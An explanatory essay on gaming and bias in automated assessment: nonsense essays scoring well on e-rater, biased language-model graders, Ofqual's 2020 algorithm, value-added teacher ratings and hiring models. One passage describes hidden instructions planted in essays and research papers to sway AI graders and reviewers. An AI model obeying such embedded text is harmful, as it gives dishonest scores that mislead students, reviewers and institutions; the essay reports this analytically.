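In 2014 Perelman, a writing researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three students wrote a program called BABEL that turns one to three keywords into a meaningless essay that looks grammatical and is full of long words. They built it in four weeks, meeting weekly, and its essays got high scores from all four scoring engines they could try.

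Perelman paid to submit 38 of these essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE. All scored between 4 and 6, and 16 got a 6. One of those 16 included the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Fourteen of the 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit.

ETS repeated the test on a much larger scale and confirmed the result. Cahill and colleagues generated 106,239 BABEL essays for five writing tasks, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. A 2016 version, with a new measure of coherence, lowered many of these scores to a 3 but did not change the scores for a task that asks students to compare two sources.

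The essays' vocabulary helps explain these scores. Its rarity was entirely outside the range found in genuine essays. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because a weighted sum keeps adding credit as words get rarer, even beyond anything in the essays that ETS used to set the weights.

It also makes BABEL essays easy to catch. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier on the same features, and it separated 41,260 BABEL and genuine essays without error. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests, and it flagged 90, by the paper's detailed counts (the abstract gives 76, the figure for one of the five tasks). Human graders had given all but one of the 90 a score of 1 or judged them impossible to score. In a high-stakes test, ETS would send a flagged essay to a person.

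Perelman calls the filter a solution to a problem that doesn't exist, since no student can run BABEL in an exam room. He worries instead about students who memorise long words and learn to inflate sentences, and about teachers who feel obliged to train them to do it. ETS has some evidence against this worry. When its researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, 80% to 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words. Neither experiment settles how much a coached student could gain, because BABEL essays are far more extreme than anything a student would write and the synonym test did not change the length of the essays.

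Cahill and colleagues accept that BABEL is only one way of gaming the engine, so they also tried a more general measure of whether an essay's words belong together. On a short opinion essay, the measure separated nonsense from genuine writing almost completely. On the two-source task, the two overlapped a lot, so a strict threshold would also have flagged honest students.

### The case for machine scoring

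Human grading is expensive and less reliable than people tend to assume. ETS found that a score from one essay and one reader is not dependable, so a good test needs at least two essays, each scored by at least two readers. Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005), in *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, studied 5,950 people who took the GRE writing test twice. They compared how well different ways of scoring one sitting predicted the score from the other, which was always based on at least four human readings.

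| Scoring method for each essay | Predictions within half a point |
|---|---|
| One human | 72.9% |
| One human, checked by e-rater | 75.5% |
| Two humans | 76.6% |
| One human averaged with e-rater | 77.7% |

How well a score predicts the same person's writing on another day is stronger evidence than a kappa, which only measures agreement on the same essays. By this measure, adding the machine was at least as good as adding a second human grader. The measure would still favour an engine that rewards length if human graders also reward it and wordy writers are wordy on both days.

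*Automated Essay Scoring* also lists speed, consistency and constant availability among the advantages of machine scoring. A student practising at home can get a score on a draft within seconds and try again, and an error of half a point matters much less than it would in an exam. The student also has little reason to pad an essay when no one else will see the score.

### Language models as graders

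Developers can use a language model to score essays in two ways. They can train it on essays that people have scored, as with the older engines, except that the model learns patterns from the text instead of using a fixed list of features. Or they can give a general chatbot model the scoring guide and an essay and ask for a score, without training it on graded essays. In either case, the model can respond to what the words mean, so crude nonsense should be less likely to score well. But the basis for its scores is harder to inspect than a list of a dozen features.

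In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained a model called XLNet on persuasive essays by American students. It agreed well with human graders by several measures, including weighted kappa. It also slightly widened the gaps in the human scores, which were higher for girls than for boys and higher for White students than for Black students.

ETS researchers asked GPT-4o to score about 13,000 argumentative essays using the same guide as human graders. According to The Hechinger Report, the model's scores averaged 2.8 out of 6, compared with 3.7 from people. It scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than the human graders did, and White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower. Adding 0.9 to every score would correct the average gap, but not the extra 0.2 that Asian American students lost. On the GRE, e-rater had slightly favoured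 Asian test-takers, so replacing one engine with another can reverse a bias instead of removing it. The researchers could not explain the extra penalty, and newer models may not share it, so each model needs its own test.

Unlike the older engines, language models can also be manipulated by instructions hidden in an essay, because they receive their own instructions and the essay as text and do not reliably keep the two apart. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be favourable. This shows that people will try the tactic when the stakes are high enough, but not how often it works.

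State testing programmes have adopted machine scoring on a large scale. Texas began using it for most written answers in its school tests in 2024. The Texas Education Agency said that its engine was trained on about 3,000 answers scored by people and was not a generative model like ChatGPT. The agency also said that people would rescore about a quarter of the answers and that the change would save $15 million to $20 million a year.

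NBC10 Boston reported in 2025 that an AI scoring fault had given wrong scores to about 1,400 essays in Massachusetts state tests, fewer than one in 500, across 145 districts. People were rereading about 10% of the machine-scored essays, but it was a teacher in Lowell who noticed that her pupils' preliminary scores did not match their writing. A random check of one essay in ten will usually reveal a common fault, but it will miss about nine in ten of the essays affected by a rare one.

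### Whether graders correct a machine's mistakes

Human review helps only if the reviewers change wrong scores. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list showing which were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. That mark was too harsh for some of the exercises, which had four right answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the rest, which had one right answer and deserved a 2. Each teacher was told at random that the proposed mark came from either a colleague or an algorithm, and then gave their own mark.

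When the proposal was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 for those who thought it came from an algorithm. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposal was too lenient, they found no significant difference, but the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect of the same size.

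The 1.39 points may matter more than the 22%. The list of right answers made the fair mark easy to work out, yet teachers were still far from it when they believed a colleague had proposed the 5. Every group saw a proposed mark, so the experiment can't show how much of this distance the proposal caused. But it suggests that reviewers often fail to correct a wrong mark, whether it came from a person or a machine.

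Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the AI effect to teachers' belief in the algorithm's ability. Yet teachers rated the algorithm's ability below a colleague's in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that account. The researchers measured these beliefs after the teachers had given their marks, and call the evidence suggestive. The effect appeared strongest among teachers who were younger, more educated or more confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. The exercise was also hypothetical, so a careless mark would not harm a real pupil. However, a tired grader with a hundred real essays to check and no list of right answers might defer to the machine more.

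One remedy is to make reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the machine's. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tried this with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, with AI advice that was sometimes deliberately wrong. When the advice was wrong, those who had answered before seeing it had 1.9 times the odds of ending up with the experts' answer. When the advice was right, they did slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance. The task was not grading, but the result favours the GRE's arrangement, in which the first reader scores the essay independently, over one in which people approve or change a score they are shown.

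### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020 the government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic, so pupils had to be graded without sitting them. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to submit a grade for each pupil and to rank the pupils in each subject. The teachers were generous, and their grades would have put about 38% of A-level results, on which university places depend, at A or A*, compared with about 25% the year before.

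Ofqual therefore used an algorithm for all but small classes. For each grade in each subject at each school, it calculated the share of pupils who should receive it:

share = C + r(q − p).

C is the share of the school's pupils who had received that grade over the previous three years. Ofqual used the exams each group had taken when younger to predict the share who would get that grade, q for this year's pupils and p for the earlier pupils. The difference q − p adjusts for this year's class being stronger or weaker than the earlier ones. r is the fraction of this year's pupils whose earlier results were on record. The algorithm then assigned the grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them.

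Suppose nobody at a school got an A* in physics in those three years, and this year's class had earlier results similar to those of previous classes. Then C = 0 and q = p, so no student, however good at physics, could get more than an A.

Pupils could not alter other people's past results in the way that a student can pad an essay. Teachers could move one pupil up the ranking only by moving another down, and they could not create an extra A. The algorithm kept grades close to the previous year's level by using a school's past results as a proxy for a pupil's attainment, so its errors fell on strong pupils in schools with weak records.

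As an exception, schools with five or fewer pupils in a subject kept their teachers' grades, because there were too few results to support a calculation. Such small classes are more common in private schools, where the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with about two points in state comprehensives.

The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' A-level grades. Pupils protested, and on 17 August, four days after the results came out, the government let them keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. This removed the penalty for attending a school with a weak record, but also allowed the generous grading that Ofqual had built the algorithm to prevent.

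## Teacher ratings from test scores: noise, cheating and dismissal

In the 2010s many American school districts used pupils' test results to grade their teachers, roughly the reverse of Ofqual's use of a school's past results to grade its pupils. A class's average score depends mostly on who is in the class, so districts used value-added models, which compare pupils' scores with those of similar pupils elsewhere. Districts wanted good teaching, and the proxy they chose for it was a teacher's estimated effect on one or two tests.

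### The value-added equation

In a simple version, the model for a pupil of teacher j is

this year's score = a + b × last year's score + c × pupil's traits + θⱼ + u + e.

θⱼ is the teacher's effect, u is anything else that affects the whole class that year, such as a flu outbreak in test week, and e is whatever is left over for the individual pupil. A program fits the equation to every pupil in the district. A teacher's estimate is then roughly the average amount by which her pupils beat their predicted scores or fell short of them. The traits in a standard model for New York City, used in *Optimal Shrinkage Estimation of Fixed Effects in Linear Panel Data Models* (2023), are gender, ethnicity, special education status, eligibility for free or cheaper lunches, and whether the pupil is still learning English. Teachers there had an average of 24.5 pupils a year.

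One year's estimate contains the teacher's effect plus noise. As *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression* (2025) sets out, the variance of the noise for a class of n pupils is

variance of u + (variance of e) / n.

Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 1 across all pupils, and that the standard deviation is 0.15 for teachers' true effects, 0.6 for the pupil-level leftover e, and 0.09 for the class-wide noise u. These values are plausible and chosen to keep the sums simple. In a class of 25, the average of e has a standard deviation of 0.6/√25 = 0.12. Adding the class-wide noise gives √(0.12² + 0.09²) = 0.15, the same as for teachers' true effects, so half the variance in one year's estimates is noise.

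A perfectly average teacher would then have a 2.3% chance of being estimated at −0.30 or lower in any one year. In a state with 10,000 such teachers, this would happen to about 230 of them every year.

### Shrinkage and stability

Statisticians deal with such noise by shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average according to how unreliable it is. The estimate is multiplied by

r = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of noise).

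Here r is ½, so an estimate of −0.30 becomes −0.15. For a class of ten, r is only about 0.34, and the same estimate becomes −0.10. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) explains that this shrinkage understates how good or bad the true outliers are but makes the estimates more accurate overall. If all classes were the same size, shrinkage would not change which teachers came last.

If effects follow a normal distribution, a teacher with 25 pupils and an estimated effect of −0.30 is in the lowest 8% of estimates. She has only a 28% chance of actually being among the weakest 8% of teachers, and an 8% chance of being better than average. The score is therefore good evidence that she is below average, but not that she is one of the worst.

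If teachers' true effects never changed, the correlation between one year's estimates and the next would equal r. *The Intertemporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates* (McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues, 2009) reports correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 for elementary teachers in Florida and 0.3 to 0.7 for middle-school teachers. The example's r of 0.5 is therefore at the top of the range for elementary schools. Averaging three years of estimates would raise r to 0.75.

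### Sarah Wysocki and IMPACT

Washington, D.C., introduced its IMPACT evaluation system in 2009 under schools chancellor Michelle Rhee, who wanted to reward strong teachers and remove weak ones. Value-added scores initially made up half the rating for teachers who had them. According to NCTQ's *A close encounter with IMPACT*, the district had previously rated 0.2% of its teachers "ineffective" and about 5% as failing to meet expectations. Under IMPACT, 19% were in the two lowest categories.

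Sarah Wysocki was a fifth-grade teacher finishing her second year. Her observers rated her highly, and an assistant principal had urged her to share her methods with colleagues, according to the Education Writers Association's *One Teacher Feels Impact of 'Value-Added' Evaluations*. But her value-added score was low, and the district dismissed her in 2011. She appealed and lost (Loewus, 2012, *When Value-Added Scores Don't Make Sense*). Jason Kamras, who created IMPACT, said that such a gap between observations and scores was "quite rare" and did not necessarily mean that anything had gone wrong.

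Wysocki's explanation was that her pupils' earlier scores had been inflated. More than half of them had come from an elementary school under investigation for unusually many erasures on its tests. She said that some who had scored "advanced" the year before arrived unable to read.

### How altered scores harm the next teacher

Suppose that somebody at the earlier school raised the scores of 13 of a teacher's 25 pupils by 0.5, and that b in the equation is 0.7. The model now expects each of those pupils to score 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 more than they otherwise would. The class's expected average rises by

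0.35 × 13/25 = 0.18.

An honest teacher of average ability will fall 0.18 below that expectation. With the noise from the earlier example, her chance of an estimate of −0.30 or lower rises from 2.3% to about 22%.

Rating teachers by test scores creates a moral hazard, because a teacher who alters her pupils' answers may earn a bonus while their next teacher gets a worse rating. Thomas and Uminsky warn that teachers who don't cheat may lose their jobs this way. The risk of a worse rating also gives an honest teacher a reason to start cheating, since altering answers would restore her own score and lower the next teacher's.

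### What investigators found in Washington

In 2011 USA Today reported that 103 Washington schools had been flagged for above-average numbers of answers changed from wrong to right. According to *Closing Memorandum for File 11-000491* (Anderson, 2013), the record of a federal investigation, the testing company's scanners graded the darkness of each pencil mark from 0 to 15, counting a 4 as an erasure and anything darker as an answer. Software then picked out classrooms with far more wrong-to-right changes than normal.

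Attention centred on one school, Noyes, where each teacher had received an $8,000 bonus for higher scores in 2008 and again in 2010, according to The Hechinger Report. The city's inspector general confirmed cheating there. *Report Confirms Cheating at One D.C. School* (Samuels, 2012) describes a teacher who looked over pupils' shoulders and silently pointed at wrong answers until the pupils changed them.

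Adell Cothorne, a former principal of Noyes, claimed in a lawsuit that the district had knowingly used inflated scores to obtain federal money. Anderson reports that Cothorne had seen possible tampering with practice tests but had no direct knowledge of tampering with the official ones. Federal investigators, who drew on interviews with 48 people, found one instance of cheating on the official tests and no evidence for her claim about federal money. A separate inquiry into the 2011 tests confirmed cheating in two of the 60 classrooms it examined, according to DC Public Schools' *Independent Test Security Investigators Release 2011 DC CAS Report* (2012).

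Several investigations concluded that cheating was not widespread, but they were limited. The inspector general did not extend his inquiry beyond Noyes because, he said, erasures alone do not prove cheating and there were too few leads elsewhere. The federal investigators said they could not work out what the true scores would have been. Nobody established that anyone had altered the scores of Wysocki's pupils. Her explanation is plausible, but noise or a year in which her pupils learned less than usual could also have produced a low estimate.

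The evidence is much stronger in some other cities. Georgia investigators concluded in 2011 that educators had cheated at 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools they examined. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for Chicago classes where scores jumped and then fell back the following year, and where many pupils gave suspiciously similar strings of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms a year. Even at this rate, a fair number of honest teachers would receive pupils who arrived with inflated scores.

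### The secret formula in Houston

Scores can also be wrong because of a simple mistake. Ujifusa (2014), in *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores*, reported that calculation errors gave 44 of the 440 teachers with value-added scores in Washington, D.C., the wrong rating for 2012–13, half too low and half too high. The district had dismissed one of these 44 teachers because of the mistake and said it was trying to reinstate the teacher.

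Teachers in Houston had no way to find such a mistake. Their district bought value-added scores from a software company, SAS, which kept its formula and code secret even from the district. The scores made up half of a teacher's appraisal for several years. The district also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective based on their scores. It fell well short of that goal, removing between 20% and 25% of them a year.

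The software divided each teacher's estimate by its standard error (the typical size of the noise) and sorted the results into five ratings, with the lowest given for any result below −2. In the class of 25, an estimate of −0.30 with a standard error of 0.15 gives a result of exactly −2, so a tiny change in one pupil's answers could move the teacher into the lowest rating.

The Houston teachers' union and several teachers sued, and in May 2017 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed one of their claims to go to trial. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) found that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, which violated their constitutional right to due process by putting them at unfair risk of losing their jobs by mistake. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores. It also told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying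 to rerun the whole district's analysis, which might change everyone else's scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with much more access to the code than any teacher had.

The judge compared the case to one in which an employer dismissed air traffic controllers over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed the samples. He added that the district did not have to publish SAS's trade-secret formula, but it could not base dismissals on a formula that nobody could check.

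The teachers lost their other claims, including the argument that the scores were too unreliable to be rationally connected to good teaching. The constitution allows a government to use a "blunt tool", and the teachers' own expert, the economist Jesse Rothstein, had agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effects on test results. The court therefore ruled on whether anyone could verify the calculation, and left open whether a correctly calculated score was a good measure of teaching.

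The two sides settled that October, before trial. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national body, said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

### One teacher's score in New York

Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher on Long Island, challenged her score even though she had not lost her job or any pay because of it. In 2012–13 the state gave her 14 out of 20 for her pupils' growth in test scores. The next year it gave her 1 out of 20 and rated her "ineffective", although her pupils' results had hardly changed. In both years, her pupils met the state's standards at about twice the average rate.

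The state replied that Lederman was confusing achievement with growth. Her pupils started out strong but improved less than similar pupils elsewhere, and among the 100 teachers with the most similar pupils, only three received an "ineffective" rating. The model does measure growth, but strong pupils may have little room to improve. One of her pupils had a near-perfect mathematics score in third grade, and the model predicted an even higher one in fourth grade. The pupil got 64 questions right and two wrong, and Lederman received a growth score of 27 out of 100 for that result. A test with a ceiling puts a systematic error into the scores of teachers with able classes, and more years of data will not remove it.

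In *Matter of Lederman v King*, McDonough (2016) set Lederman's rating aside as arbitrary. The judge cited this problem, her small classes, the unexplained drop from 14 to 1, and the state's fixed quotas, which put 7% of teachers in the lowest category every year however much pupils had improved. He declined to rule on the system as a whole because New York had already suspended using these scores in decisions about teachers' jobs. The following year Lederman's rating returned to "effective". Noise as large as that in the class of 25 could produce a swing like hers, so the episode is weak evidence either way about how well she taught.

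### The case for using the scores

The best argument for value-added scores is that they predict college attendance and earnings, which people care about more than test results. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, linked the school records of about 2.5 million children in a large American city to their later tax records. Having a teacher with value-added one standard deviation higher for a single year raised the chance of attending college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37%, and raised earnings at age 28 by about 1.3%. The gain is small for one pupil, but a teacher may have hundreds of pupils in a career. Keeping a very weak teacher therefore does harm too, though the pupils affected are harder to identify than a dismissed teacher.

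There is also evidence that IMPACT worked. In *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (2015), Dee and Wyckoff compared teachers just above and just below the cut-off for a rating that would lead to dismissal if repeated. Which side these teachers fall on is largely due to noise, so the comparison is close to an experiment. The share who left voluntarily was 11 percentage points higher among those just below the cut-off, an increase of more than half. Those who stayed improved their later IMPACT scores by 0.27 teacher-level standard deviations.

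Improved IMPACT scores could partly reflect teachers learning how to please observers or prepare pupils for the test. NCTQ mentions reports of teachers who felt pressure to send difficult pupils out of the room or change their planned lessons to boost their scores. However, *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (Adnot, Dee and colleagues, 2017) found that after low-rated teachers left, scores in the affected grades rose by 0.21 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.14 in reading. Gains this large are hard to explain if the ratings were mostly noise, but test gains don't show whether pupils learned more of what the tests leave out.

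### Rothstein's test

Rothstein had earlier raised a different doubt in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010). A fifth-grade teacher cannot change what her pupils learned in fourth grade. If a value-added model shows that she had an "effect" on their fourth-grade progress, the pupils were not assigned to her class at random. Rothstein ran this test on North Carolina data and found large "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade gains.

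Regression to the mean can distort teacher ratings. If a principal regularly gives one teacher the pupils who made the biggest gains the year before, that teacher will appear to have held them back when some of those gains fade. False gains from cheating in the earlier year have the same effect.

Goldhaber and Chaplin (2015), in *Assessing the "Rothstein Falsification Test"*, replied that a model can fail the test without being biased. If a school assigns pupils by last year's scores, future teachers will be associated with past progress, but a model that adjusts for those scores already accounts for the difference. Failing the test therefore shows that schools sort pupils. Whether the sorting biases the ratings depends on whether schools use information missing from the model, such as a principal's knowledge of which children have trouble at home.

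Random assignment avoids this problem. Kane and Staiger (2008), in *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement*, studied 78 pairs of Los Angeles classrooms that had been randomly assigned to teachers. The teachers' earlier value-added scores predicted the differences between the classes with no detectable bias, although about half the effect faded each year. Chetty and colleagues studied teachers who moved between schools or grades. When a teacher with a high score left, the next group of pupils did worse, and the drop was within about 3% of what the teacher's score predicted.

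Rothstein repeated this analysis in North Carolina and got a similar result. But he also found that when better teachers arrived, the incoming pupils had already scored higher the year before. After adjusting for this, he estimated in 2017 that the variance of the bias was perhaps 10% to 35% of the variance of teachers' true effects. Chetty and colleagues answered that the earlier scores are not an independent check, because some of the same data had gone into the teachers' ratings. Both sides now accept that the scores contain real information about teachers' effects on tests, but they still disagree about how much bias remains.

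### Averages and individuals

Researchers studying thousands of teachers can learn a lot from scores that are half noise. Hull and Kolesár explain that because the size of the noise is known, researchers can estimate how much teachers or schools vary without knowing how good any particular one is. Researchers can also estimate how well value-added predicts pupils' later lives.

A district deciding whether to dismiss a teacher has no such average to rely on. Suppose 1,000 teachers in the earlier example have an estimate of −0.30. Replacing them with average teachers would raise their classes' scores by about 0.15, a substantial gain, but about 79 of the dismissed teachers would have been better than average. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how one weighs the pupils' interests against the teachers'.

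It also depends on what else the district knows. If an independent observation were as reliable as the test score and put the same teacher at +0.30, the best estimate of her effect would be exactly average. Wysocki's good observation ratings should therefore have counted for a lot, if observers and tests were measuring roughly the same thing. The Houston teachers alleged that their district pressed supervisors to bring observation ratings into line with value-added scores. The district denied it, and the court left the dispute unresolved. Under such a policy, the ratings would no longer be an independent check on the scores.

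The research may also overstate how well the scores would work as a basis for dismissal. Chetty and colleagues used data mostly from years when value-added scores had little effect on teachers' careers, and they warned that higher stakes could encourage cheating or teaching to the test.

The broadest evidence on evaluation reforms comes from *The Effect of Teacher Evaluation on Achievement and Attainment* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2021), which compared states using the different times at which 44 states and Washington, D.C., introduced major reforms between 2009 and 2017. On average, the reforms had no detectable effect on test scores, and the study could rule out gains as small as 0.015 standard deviations. This is consistent with the results from Washington, D.C., which dismissed hundreds of teachers and paid large bonuses, because most states did neither on that scale, and most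 continued to rate nearly all their teachers as satisfactory. The finding suggests that few places have been willing or able to copy Washington's approach.

The scores have become less common in teachers' evaluations. A 2015 federal law stopped the national government from requiring states to judge teachers by test results. The National Council on Teacher Quality counted 43 states that required some measure of pupils' growth in evaluations in 2015, and 30 in 2022. These measures need not be value-added scores, and far fewer places use them to dismiss teachers. In 2024 New York passed a law allowing districts to leave test results out of evaluations.

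Value-added is still common in research and in judging whole schools, where larger numbers of pupils reduce the noise. Hull and Kolesár note that New York City publishes value-added measures of its schools to help parents choose. In data from Charlotte, North Carolina, they found that most measures of a school's popularity were uncorrelated with its value-added, so parents there might have learned something from such a measure. They also used the city's school lottery to test the scores for bias and found none on average. Noise can still lead parents to pick the wrong school, but they can usually move their child, which makes the mistake much easier to undo than a teacher's mistaken dismissal.

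## Hiring tools that learn from past hiring decisions

A school district has test results for every teacher it rates this way, but an employer sees the work only of the applicants it hires. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a 2021 survey in which 94% of employers in the United States, Britain and Germany used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates. Some tools only check that a résumé lists the required qualifications. Others use machine learning to predict which applicants will succeed, so their developers have to choose a recorded outcome that counts as success.

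### The labels a hiring model can learn

The employer's goal is to find people who will do the job well. None of the usual labels measures that directly.

| Label | Who shapes it | How it can depart from future performance |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter approves the résumé | A recruiter, sometimes in half a minute | Repeats the recruiter's tastes and mistakes |
| Applicant passes the interview | The interviewers | Favours people who talk well about work over people who do it well |
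| Employer makes an offer | The hiring team | Depends on "cultural fit" and on who else applied that month |
| New employee stays | The employee and the manager | People leave good jobs for family reasons or better pay, and stay in bad ones for lack of an alternative |
| Manager gives a high rating | The manager | Reflects the manager's biases, and exists only for people the firm hired |

The labels near the top are plentiful but mostly record opinions about applicants, while those near the bottom are closer to the goal but scarce. At the company Li and colleagues studied, only 296 of nearly 49,000 applicants in the first two years had a performance rating on record. Ratings aren't neutral either. Li and colleagues cite research in which managers underestimated women's potential.

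Developers who want more data often train a model to predict the recruiter's decision. Others train it to predict hiring, but count everyone the recruiter did not interview as a failure. This is like counting untested patients as free of stroke. The model learns whom recruiters rejected, without any evidence that those rejections were right. Li and colleagues cite research showing that both practices tend to make a model more biased against racial minorities.

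### Amazon's résumé tool

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported in the Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that by 2015 the company had found the ratings for technical jobs unfair to women. The models had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

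The word "women's" counts against an applicant if past recruiters hired women at a lower rate than men, because the model copies that pattern. It can also count against her if the model rewards résumés for resembling the typical past résumé. A mostly male pool does not fully explain the penalty. If 900 men and 100 women had applied, equally qualified, and the company had hired 10% of each, a model predicting the company's hires would have had no basis for marking the word down.

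Amazon's engineers edited the programs to ignore these terms, but the models might still find other ways to discriminate. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the company had abandoned the tool for this reason by early 2017. Dastin also reported that the results were almost random, so the tool may have been too inaccurate to keep even without the bias. The account comes from unnamed insiders.

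### A bonus for uncertainty

Li and colleagues asked whether a model could learn from past hiring without simply favouring the kinds of people a firm already hires. They studied 88,666 applications to a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and 90% of the interviews did not lead to a hire. The model was trained to predict whether an interviewed applicant would receive and accept an offer.

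They compared two models. Both started with the outcomes of interviews from 2016 and 2017, then chose whom to interview from later applicants, retraining after every hundred. The standard model ranked applicants by their predicted chance of joining the firm. The other model treated hiring as a "bandit" problem, a term from slot machines. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far will never find out whether another pays more. The model therefore added a bonus for applicants it knew little about:

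score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × B.

With a single characteristic x, the formula for B is

B = |x − x̄| / √V, where V = Σ(xⱼ − x̄)².

Here x̄ is the average of x, and V is the sum of squared distances from that average over everyone in the training data. An applicant who differs from the average in a way that is rare in the training data gets a large bonus. Each interview adds to V, which shrinks the bonus. With many characteristics, V becomes a matrix that also accounts for how they vary together. The number 1.96 comes from the usual 95% confidence interval, so the score is roughly the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data.

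Suppose x is 1 for theatre graduates and 0 for everyone else, and 100 of 2,500 past interviewees studied theatre. Then x̄ = 0.04 and V = 96, so a theatre graduate gets a bonus of 0.19 and everyone else gets about 0.01. A theatre graduate with a predicted chance of 10% scores 0.29 and ranks above an applicant who didn't study theatre and has a predicted chance of 20%, who scores 0.21.

After the firm interviews 300 more theatre graduates, the bonus for this group falls to 0.09. If the model still predicts a 10% chance for them, they score 0.19 and rank behind the other applicant. If many of the 300 did well, the prediction will have risen and later theatre graduates will need the bonus less.

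The table compares the people each method would have chosen to interview in 2018 and 2019.

| Method | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share the firm would hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models chose far more people whom the firm would hire than its recruiters did. But the standard model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants, who made up about 13% of the pool. Adding the bonus raised their share well above 13% but lowered the hiring rate by about five percentage points.

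The model's inputs included each applicant's race, ethnicity and gender, and American law restricts treating applicants differently on those grounds. When Li and colleagues removed this information, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. The estimated hiring rate fell only slightly. Much of the gain in diversity therefore depended on information that an employer may not be allowed to use.

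### Estimating outcomes for people the firm never interviewed

The 32% and 27% are estimates, because the company had never interviewed most of the applicants the models chose. This is the selective-labels problem that also affected untested patients. Li and colleagues dealt with it partly by giving more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled people the recruiters usually rejected. For a model that chooses N applicants,

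estimated hiring rate = (1/N) Σ Yᵢ / pᵢ.

The sum covers the applicants whom both the model and the recruiters chose. Yᵢ is 1 if the firm hired the applicant and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the chance that recruiters would interview someone with the same recorded characteristics. If that chance is 5%, each interviewed applicant counts as 20 people, representing themselves and 19 similar applicants whom nobody interviewed.

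The method fails if recruiters noticed something on the résumés that the data left out. They had less opportunity for this than doctors, because they never met the applicants. But they could see the name of an applicant's university, while the model had only its rank and location.

The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which made it possible to compare strict recruiters with much more lenient ones. The few people approved by a strict recruiter did no better at interview than the many approved by a lenient one, though they should have if recruiters could spot hidden talent. Among applicants who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter, those with high model scores were more likely to join the firm.

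In live use, the bonus would also produce some of the missing outcomes. If a model sent 50 theatre graduates to interviews, the firm would learn how all 50 did. In this retrospective study, the model could learn only from those the recruiters had also interviewed, perhaps five of the 50. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned over the 16 months. The bonus sped up learning in simulations where the quality of one group rose sharply, but only a live trial could show that a firm benefits in this way.

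The bonus also does not change the label the model learns from. If hiring teams undervalue Black applicants, interviewing more of them will lead to more rejections, and the model will lower its predictions for them. Li and colleagues found that the models' scores tended to correlate better with later job ratings than the recruiters' preferences did, but very few employees had ratings. Their estimates also assume that hiring teams would keep the same standards if nearly three times as many good candidates arrived. A firm with a fixed number of vacancies might hold fewer interviews instead.

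### Language models reading résumés

An employer can now ask a general language model to score résumés without training it on the company's own decisions. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues gave five models about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with the applicants' apparent race and gender assigned at random. The models scored women higher than similarly qualified men, and scored Black men lower. The differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points at a given cut-off score.

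The effect is small for one application, but a large employer may process hundreds of thousands. As with essay scoring, newer tools can reverse an older tool's bias. These models favoured women, whereas Amazon's had penalised them. Developers have since replaced the models studied, including GPT-4o.

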